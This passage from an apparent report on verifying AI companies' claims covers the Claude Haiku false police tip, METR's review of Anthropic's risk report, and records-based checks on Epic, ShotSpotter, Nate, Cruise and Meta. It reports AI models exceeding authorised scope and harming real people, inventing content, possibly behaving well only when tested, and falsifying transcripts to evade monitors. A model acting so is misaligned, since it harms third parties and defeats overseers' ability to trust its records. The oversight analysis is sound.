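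The Philadelphia police did have a record to compare with Anthropic's account. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about having seen someone matching the description, although the site did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

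Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police records show that the tip arrived and what happened to it, but not when Anthropic first knew about it. An overseer would need the date a monitor or staff member first flagged the transcript. If that was in July, the company was slow to report the incident, and if it was in October, the monitoring was slow to find it. The log entry may have been hard to spot because nothing had failed technically. The test had sent the model to the page, the form went through, and no instruction forbade submitting it. To recognise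 the problem, a monitor would have had to notice that the content was invented.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An overseer should be able to see from the log how long each alert waited for a human response. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, though, because internet access was part of that test.

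### An outside review of a company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim than any of these incident reports, arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit some of the harm.

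In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but not with all of Anthropic's reasons. They based their judgement mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The conclusion may not hold for more capable models, because limited ability would no longer be a protection.

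Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and been unable to find out. This one case does not show that companies usually withhold unflattering examples, and there can be good security reasons for leaving them out. When a company can't publish its examples, an overseer can at least choose a random sample to inspect and report whether it supports the published description.

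The reviewers worked only from the report, without inspecting the logs behind it. METR had much more access when it reviewed another section, on the use of AI to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's view.

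### What behaviour can't prove

Better access to test results and logs may not be enough to check claims about hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper published in May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control, and cannot cause a catastrophe. This evidence usually comes from behavioural tests, in which people give the model tasks and observe what it does.

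They argue by comparing two models, one with no hidden objective and one that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Both produce the same test record, so no method that uses only that record can distinguish them. Zhao's proof that an agent's log cannot establish its own completeness has the same structure. More tests help only if the second model fails to recognise some of them, and an evaluator cannot tell from a clean record whether that happened.

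Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the access that each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments seems to assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. In each of the seven instruments they discuss in detail, at least some claims assume more access than evaluators routinely get. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, does best because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure. California's SB-53 law does worst because evaluators lack the access needed to check claims about catastrophic abilities. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text.

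Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model has a certain ability, or that its bias stays within stated limits. For hidden objectives, they want voluntary trials of evidence from inside the model. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The evaluator would also switch off parts of the model to see which ones produce a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. These methods need access that outside evaluators rarely have, and a company could train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu concede that evidence from inside the model might turn out to be as fragile as behavioural tests, so they want several methods to agree.

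Research on *AI control* offers the best reply. An overseer may not need to know whether a model has a hidden objective if the company can show that its safeguards would contain the model either way. The company then has to show that its monitor reads every transcript, catches staged sabotage at a measured rate, and alerts people who respond in time, all of which an overseer can test. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this addresses a different question, since many laws concern the model itself. That may be a reason to rewrite the laws. Seth and Sankarapu themselves recommend that laws separate claims that behavioural tests can support from claims that a hidden property is absent.

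Control has its own weakness, because staged sabotage includes only the methods that whoever stages it can think of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to falsify the transcripts that a monitor would read. Control is therefore a convincing reply for models no more capable than the staged attackers, but much less convincing for stronger ones.

| Claim | Can logs settle it? | Evidence needed |
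|---|---|---|
| The filter ran on every request | Yes | Filter decisions matched to billed requests on every route |
| A particular incident occurred | Usually | The transcript, and a record kept by whoever was affected |
| The filter misses under 5% of harmful requests | Only as an estimate | Expert labels on a random sample of the traffic that passed |
| No serious incident occurred | Only within the limits of the search | The search's coverage, and its detection rate on staged incidents |
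| The model would behave safely in conditions it has not yet met | No | Tests in those conditions, evidence from inside the model, or safeguards that work regardless |

The difficulty in the last row has already led to a disagreement over real transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models recognising when someone is testing them. The transcripts could look the same in both cases, but only better training would give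 much reason to expect good behaviour outside a test.

A clean record in ordinary use avoids part of this problem, but it applies only to the conditions in which the company collected it. If an agent completes 30,000 tasks without an incident, and monitoring would have caught any that occurred, an overseer can be 95% confident that the incident rate for tasks of that kind is below one in 10,000. If the company then lets the agent make payments, the old record is little evidence of how it will handle money. The company can extend the agent's access in stages and start a new count at each one. It can set low spending limits at first, since the agent will have no record of making payments.

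## Checking deployment claims against customers' and partners' records

An AI company usually relies on its own monitoring to describe how its system behaves in ordinary use. But once the company has sold the system, its customers and suppliers also keep records of what happened. Hospitals record which patients fell seriously ill, police dispatchers log what officers found at an address, banks keep payment data, and cloud providers bill for the computing they supplied.

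Customers and partners keep these records to treat patients, send help or get paid, and usually write them before anyone questions the vendor's claim. Nobody has much reason to slant them, and the vendor can rarely edit them. To make a false usage figure agree with the accounts of 300 customers, a vendor would need all 300 to cooperate. Tax offices check people's returns against employers' wage reports for the same reason.

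Hospital billing codes and dispatchers' outcome codes weren't designed to test AI systems, so they may be a poor measure of what a company claims. Customers also aren't always neutral, since a hospital that has paid for a tool may not want to announce that it works poorly.

### Establishing what the customer was running

An overseer has to know which system produced the outcomes before comparing them with a claim, and integration records can show this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give an example from US hospitals in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The medical-records software sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier, includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model and more than 100 were still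 using the first, so a claim about "Epic's sepsis model" could refer to either version.

The researchers knew when each of the four health systems they studied had switched to version 2 of the sepsis model, and that each had retrained it on its own past patients. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100, and the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. An overseer who applied one health system's threshold to another's patients would badly misjudge how the model performs there.

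Permissions matter more for agents. A customer's access-control system lists the files and tools that an agent's account can use, and records when that access changed. If a vendor claims that its agent can only read invoices, but the customer's system also lets it make payments, the claim is false even if the agent has never made one.

Bills can help show how much of the work the AI did. Suppose a company claims that a model reviews a million documents a month for its clients, using about 50,000 tokens per document. At $2 per million tokens, the company's monthly bill from the model's provider should be about $100,000. If the bill is $3,000, it covers only about 30,000 documents, or 3%. The company may have used a cheaper model or its own computers for the rest, in which case it should have records of that, but otherwise people probably did the work.

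### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 76% to 83%. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 50%.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the claim on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found that the model had an AUC of 63%. It would have raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

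The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis.

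Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients. Epic told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold objection applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. Tuning might have raised the AUC, but another study from the University of Michigan (2024) found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began.

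These results are for a model that Epic has since replaced, although some hospitals still used it in 2025. Epic released version 2 in 2022 and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 82% to 92%. Epic's own figures were 83% to 86%, so this time the hospitals' records supported the company. Version 1, which the health systems had kept running in the background, reached only 65% to 84% on the same patients.

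The new model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 86% when each hospital stay counts once, but 62% when each prediction counts separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

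Hospital records are also not fully independent of the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. If it does, the model would look more accurate than it is. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small.

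### ShotSpotter and police dispatch records

ShotSpotter uses microphones and an algorithm to detect gunfire. Employees of the vendor, now called SoundThinking, listen to each suspicious sound and decide whether to alert the police. The company claims that the system is 97% accurate and that only 0.5% of its alerts are false.

SoundThinking paid a consultancy to audit these figures. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, but it counted an alert as wrong only if a client had reported a possible error and SoundThinking's review had agreed. As Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) point out, the figure leaves out errors that the police never report. Edgeworth Economics tested for this by assuming that the clients who reported least had seen more errors than they reported, and the accuracy fell by less than one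 percentage point. But that test compares clients only with one another, so it will not reveal underreporting if police everywhere seldom report an alert when they arrive and find nothing.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, uses the city's own records to examine 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Chicago dispatchers give every incident an event number, and the officers who respond report an outcome under the same number. Of the alerts, 41,830 had a recorded outcome, and in 4,556 of those cases the police had found evidence of a gun-related crime. That is 10.9% of the alerts with an outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts.

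The inspectors also tried to match the alerts to officers' reports of people they had stopped and questioned. Only 1,056 alerts matched, partly because of poor record-keeping. In about 80% of the matches, officers had written only the last five digits of the ten-digit event number, and the inspectors had to reconstruct the rest. In another 1,366 stop reports, officers mentioned ShotSpotter but gave an event number that matched no alert. Some of these officers referred to a particular alert, while others wrote only that the area had many alerts.

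In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking objects that an alert can still be correct when there is no physical evidence. The person who fired may have picked up the shell casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. It also says its alerts led police to over 800 more gunshot victims than emergency calls did. The first objection is right, so neither 97% nor 10.9% is the share of alerts caused by real gunfire.

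New York's police records narrow the range a little, because they separate alerts that officers judged unfounded from those they could not confirm. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not settle the other 771. If the officers judged correctly, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were real gunfire. Even the 5% is ten times the false-alarm rate that SoundThinking claims across all its customers, although it comes from one city in one month.

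The New York contract set a target of 90% for this measure:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in January 2022, the system sent 102 alerts and missed or wrongly dismissed 20 shootings, for a score of 102 / 122, or 84%. If it had also sent 100 false alarms, its score would have been 202 / 222, or 91%, which meets the target.

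The auditors also checked the claim that ShotSpotter gets officers to the scene five minutes faster than an emergency call by matching two sets of police records. In June 2023, the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police department argued that confirmed shootings are a poor measure of the system's value, partly because officers may confirm some shootings later. The auditors could not test this because the department does not record later confirmations.

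Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. In 2025, homicides fell by about 29% across the city and by about 32% in the areas that had had sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Because the declines were so similar, they are weak evidence about ShotSpotter's effect. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* found little effect on gun violence or on the share of cases that police solve, but noted that the technology can bring a police response to more shootings.

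A working paper in November 2026 used a different record, the outcomes of more than 41,000 shooting victims, to compare people shot on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors. Hecke reports in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (2026) that victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, which could amount to 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers calculate that settling the question by standard methods would take about 87 years of Chicago data, but they still think the benefits probably exceeded the cost of $9 million a year.

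Chicago voters backed a return of gunshot detection in a November referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). WTTW News reported in October that the city would first test a system in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims". Police could greatly improve this test by firing shots at known times and places to measure how many the system misses. To measure false alarms, they would need a second source, such as street cameras, to check alerts where officers found nothing.

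### Nate and the people behind the app

The shopping app Nate promised to complete purchases on any retail website "without human intervention", Gizmodo reports. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with fraud, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. They allege that the software completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases by itself and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did the work.

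The indictment alleges that Saniger bought the technology from another company and that it never completed purchases consistently, according to Fortune (2025). He is also accused of hiding the true rate from investors and most employees, GMA Network reports, so interviews with staff might have revealed nothing. In 2022, three years before the charges, the news site The Information reported the use of human labour.

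An investor could have tested the claim against the call centre's invoices. If an app handles 10,000 purchases a day and software completes 95% of them, as its maker claims, people handle the other 500. At five minutes each, those take about 42 hours of work, which six people could do in seven-hour shifts. If the invoices list 150 people, they could complete 12,600 purchases a day, enough to handle every purchase by hand. They may have had other duties, such as customer service, but the company would have to explain what those were.

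Timing data could provide a second check. Retailers log when a customer's details arrive on each page of the checkout, and a person typing them in leaves longer and less regular gaps than software does. Software can imitate these delays, but a company claiming full automation has no obvious reason to slow down its system.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters (2024). Cruise had to report the crash to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but its report left out the dragging.

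The car's cameras had recorded what happened after the first stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had initially shown it only the footage up to that stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems had interfered in some meetings and staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm's report also disclosed a Justice Department investigation (Liedtke, 2024).

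An incident report can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Here the account stopped before the event ended. An overseer should therefore check when the account ends as well as whether each statement is true. The simplest remedy is to require the complete recording, with an unbroken time stamp, along with the written report, and to watch the recording before hearing the company's explanation.

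California withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for improving its reporting, according to Chapman's *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that postponed prosecution. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise must cooperate with further inquiries and file annual reports, and that officials gave it credit for its internal investigation. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the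 robotaxi business.

### Meta's housing adverts

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that Facebook's system for delivering housing adverts discriminated between users, and the two sides settled within a week. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advert, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see it. The department alleged that the people who saw housing adverts differed from the eligible audience by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System* to narrow the difference.

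According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the system compares the people who have seen an advert with the eligible audience and adjusts further delivery. If women make up half the eligible audience but 62% of those who have seen the advert, the variance is 12 percentage points. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2023) reports that the two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of covered adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

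The settlement required an independent reviewer, and the consultancy Guidehouse took the role. For the first reporting period, Guidehouse calculated the variance for each housing advert itself rather than only reading Meta's summary. In a later report, Guidehouse describes checking how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race and counted the times people saw each advert. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and where people live. It assigns a person to a group only if the probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse used synthetic data to test how much the results depended on such choices.

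Guidehouse issued its first report on 29 June 2023 and confirmed that Meta had met the targets then in force. It issued a second report on 30 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Meta welcomed the first result as a step towards fairer advertising and said it planned to extend the system beyond housing.

The underlying data still came from Meta. Advertisers' invoices could help confirm how often Meta showed an advert, but not to whom. If Meta's software failed to recognise a housing advert, the calculation would leave it out. For race, the targets also allow larger gaps in up to 19% of the adverts.

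### Who could obtain the records

In each case, someone made a claim that a record could contradict, and someone else could obtain that record.

| Case | Main record for testing the claim | Who held it | Route to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Patient records and model scores | Hospitals | Researchers worked at the hospitals |
| ShotSpotter | Dispatch and police outcomes | City agencies | City auditors had a mandate to inspect them |
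| Nate | Work done by contractors | The company and its call centre | Criminal investigation, after a press report |
| Cruise | Video from the car | Cruise | Regulators and prosecutors could demand it |
| Meta | Advert delivery data | Meta | Court-supervised settlement |

Only the Epic and ShotSpotter checks relied mainly on records that customers held. They also needed no permission from the vendor, which makes them the best models for an overseer who wants to start quickly. A customer can keep such checks possible by keeping its own logs and refusing contract terms that forbid it to publish test results. In the Cruise and Meta cases, the companies held the decisive data on their own computers, and the outcome depended on legal powers that overseers of AI companies often lack.

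Several customers of an AI developer could run the same kind of check on its model by pooling their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed the data separately at each health system and combined only the results, so no patient's record left its institution. Companies using the same AI model could agree on a definition of failure, count failures in their own logs, and send an overseer the totals along with the model version and settings. The overseer could then inspect a random sample of logs at each company to check that all of them had applied the definition the same way.

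These five cases cannot be used to estimate how often companies make false claims or how often such checks succeed, because they leave out false claims that nobody discovered. Five discoveries would suggest about ten false claims in total if overseers catch half of them, but about 100 if they catch 5%. Cases that end in a prosecution or a critical report also attract more attention than those in which the records support the company, as they did for Epic's second version. To estimate how common false claims are, an overseer would have to choose claims at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and check each against the best record held by someone other than the company.

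## How many records to check, and what penalties deter

An overseer who picks claims or log entries at random has to decide how many to check. If a share *p* of the records contain a violation, a randomly drawn record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 requests. A sample of 10,000 records has only a 63% chance of containing a failure, because some samples will contain two or three and others none. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 95% chance takes about 30,000 records. These figures assume independent draws from a log much larger than the sample.

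| Share of records with a violation | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at two minutes each | Chance of finding one in 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours | 1% |

Reviewers also have to label the records correctly. If they notice only 80% of failures, the overseer needs about 37,400 records instead of 30,000. If the failure rate refers only to dangerous requests, the sample can include only those requests. The service in the earlier filter example received about 6,000 of them a month, so it would take five months to receive 30,000, and the overseer would have to find every one.

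### When the sample contains no failures

A clean sample of 30,000 records does not prove that the safeguard never fails. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the overseer sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solves for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 30,000 clean records, it gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of samples this size would contain a failure. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound depends only on the number of patients, so a small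 trial gives a high bound even for a side effect the drug does not cause.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. At 10 million requests a month, it would mean 1,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that tests before release can miss such failures because a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries after release. It proposes giving each test query a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail. How these scores grow with the number of queries is then used to forecast failures at full scale.

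Good safeguards would also often fail a test that requires a sample with no failures. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 records, a safeguard that fails half as often would show at least one failure in 78% of samples of 30,000. A larger sample with some failures allowed is fairer. With 200,000 records and up to 12 failures allowed, that safeguard would pass 79% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would pass only 4% of the time.

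Records from the same customer or written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent records. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of records per group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 25 records per customer and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 records provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about one in 2,900.

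### Violations that random sampling will miss

Suppose a developer's computers ran 200,000 jobs last year, and one of them was a secret training run. An overseer who checks 1,000 jobs at random has a 0.5% chance of picking it. For a 95% chance, the overseer would have to check 95% of the jobs, or 190,000.

Sampling computing time instead of jobs would help, because a large training run uses so much computing time. If the secret run took up 23% of the developer's computing time, like the unexplained share in the earlier example, a random sample of 12 chip-hours would have a 96% chance of including part of it. But a developer that wrote its own job log could have labelled the run as customer service.

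*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save fingerprints of the model weights in their memory at random moments, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips for fingerprints that match no declared training run. For a developer with 100,000 chips, inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would need only about ten chips for a year, so catching it would take 24,300 inspections. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the design requires.

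Sampling cannot find a run on chips that are missing from the inspectors' list. Reconciling the developer's inventory with the sellers' invoices can reveal those chips, as long as the sellers' records are complete. If the invoices show 12,000 chips and the inventory lists 10,000, then 2,000 are unaccounted for.

When there is no second record to compare, the overseer can concentrate checks where a violation is most likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a deficient control 80% of the time. The chance of catching one particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three. If the auditor had good reason to think the deficiency was among ten particular controls and inspected eight of those, the chance would be 64% in a single audit. Repeating the audit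 does not help if the auditor's method cannot detect that kind of deficiency.

A skilled attempt to break a safeguard can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary test requests. Kaur considers a campaign of attacks that would defeat a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. Shifting the odds between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 by the same factor would take about 4,400 clean replies to fixed prompts. The campaign's success rates are illustrative. To measure the 90% rate, the overseer would have to try the campaign on a system known to be weak.

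A company that learns where the overseer looks can move its violations elsewhere. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends adding random checks to those triggered by warning signs. Most of the effort should still go where a company has the most to gain from cheating. Avenhaus reports in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) that, in models of arms control, cheating also concentrates there.

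### False alarms

Software can scan every record, but when violations are rare, most of its alerts may be wrong. Suppose 100 of a million records contain a violation, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the clean records. It will raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. In 2000, Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that it is still unclear how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

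Published tests can understate the share of a detector's alerts that are false, because they include far more attacks than a real log would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or misbehaving AI agents in their logs. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector the researchers trained had an AUC of 88%, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one, so about 8% of its alerts were correct. If half the sessions had been attacks, about 80% would have been correct.

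Reading the 10,094 alerts in the first example would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. A second detector with the same error rates could reduce them to about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. In either case, the overseer needs to confirm an alert before penalising anyone.

### What a penalty deters

The standard model of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In 1972 Allingham and Sandmo applied the idea to tax evasion, treating unreported income as a risky investment that pays well unless the tax office finds it. In the simplest version, cheating pays if:

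G > q × F

A penalty deters cheating if *qF* > *G*, where *G* is the gain from cheating, *q* is the probability of detection and *F* is the penalty, including any gain the company has to give back. If a false safety claim is worth $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. With a 50% chance of detection, it has to exceed only $20 million.

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a violation is at most $50,000, too little to outweigh a larger gain. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to count at least ten violations to offset a gain of $10 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have allowed a penalty of up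 to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, which at the same detection rate would offset a gain of $500,000.

False accusations weaken deterrence because honest companies risk the penalty too. If the overseer wrongly penalises an honest company 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed *G* / (*q* − 0.01) to deter. In the example, this raises the threshold from $200 million to $250 million.

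The model also leaves out several things that matter for real companies:

- **Limited liability.** A start-up with $50 million in assets can't pay a $200 million penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, it expects to lose at most $2.5 million, so no fine will deter it from cheating for $10 million.
- **Reputation.** Customers may leave a company that an overseer catches lying, which adds to the penalty. For Cruise, losing its California permit was probably worse than the $2 million it paid in penalties.
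- **Honest error.** A penalty cannot deter a false statement that the company believes. It can encourage the company to check its facts, but it may also discourage staff from looking for mistakes that they would then have to report.
- **Misjudged odds.** If managers think the chance of detection is 1% when it is really 5%, a $200 million penalty feels like $2 million. Publishing the results of checks could correct this.

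In the simple model, doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the penalty. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. An overseer of AI companies would first have to measure its detection rate, as tax authorities have tried to do with theirs.

### Why self-reports are worth keeping

Self-reporting is still useful when there are checks. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to the model of deterrence and find that it saves the authorities money, because they do not have to detect people who come forward. Those people also face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

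Suppose the penalty is $240 million and the chance of detection is 5%, so a company that cheats and stays silent faces an expected penalty of $12 million. If the overseer charges $11 million to companies that report their own violations, confessing is cheaper than staying silent. But a company that gains $10 million by cheating and then confesses still loses $1 million overall, so it does better to comply. If the overseer waived the penalty for companies that confess, they could cheat, confess and keep the gain.

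The discount for self-reporting has to be large when detection is unlikely. Halving the penalty to $120 million would not persuade the company to confess, because silence costs it only $12 million on average, and would cost nothing if there were no checks. If better checks raised the detection rate to 50%, the overseer could cut the full penalty to $24 million, and an $11 million charge for self-reporting would then be a discount of just over half.

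The lower charge should apply only to companies that come forward before an investigation starts. Otherwise they can wait to confess until someone becomes suspicious. The overseer also has to check the confession, since a company might admit to a small violation to draw attention away from a large one.

SB-53 also penalises failure to report a required incident, with the same $1 million cap. At a 5% detection rate, a company that stays silent would pay at most $50,000 on average, which may well be less than the bad publicity from reporting would cost it.

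### Announced and unannounced checks

The overseer also has to decide how much to tell the company in advance. Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game* and have studied it since the arms-control work of the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

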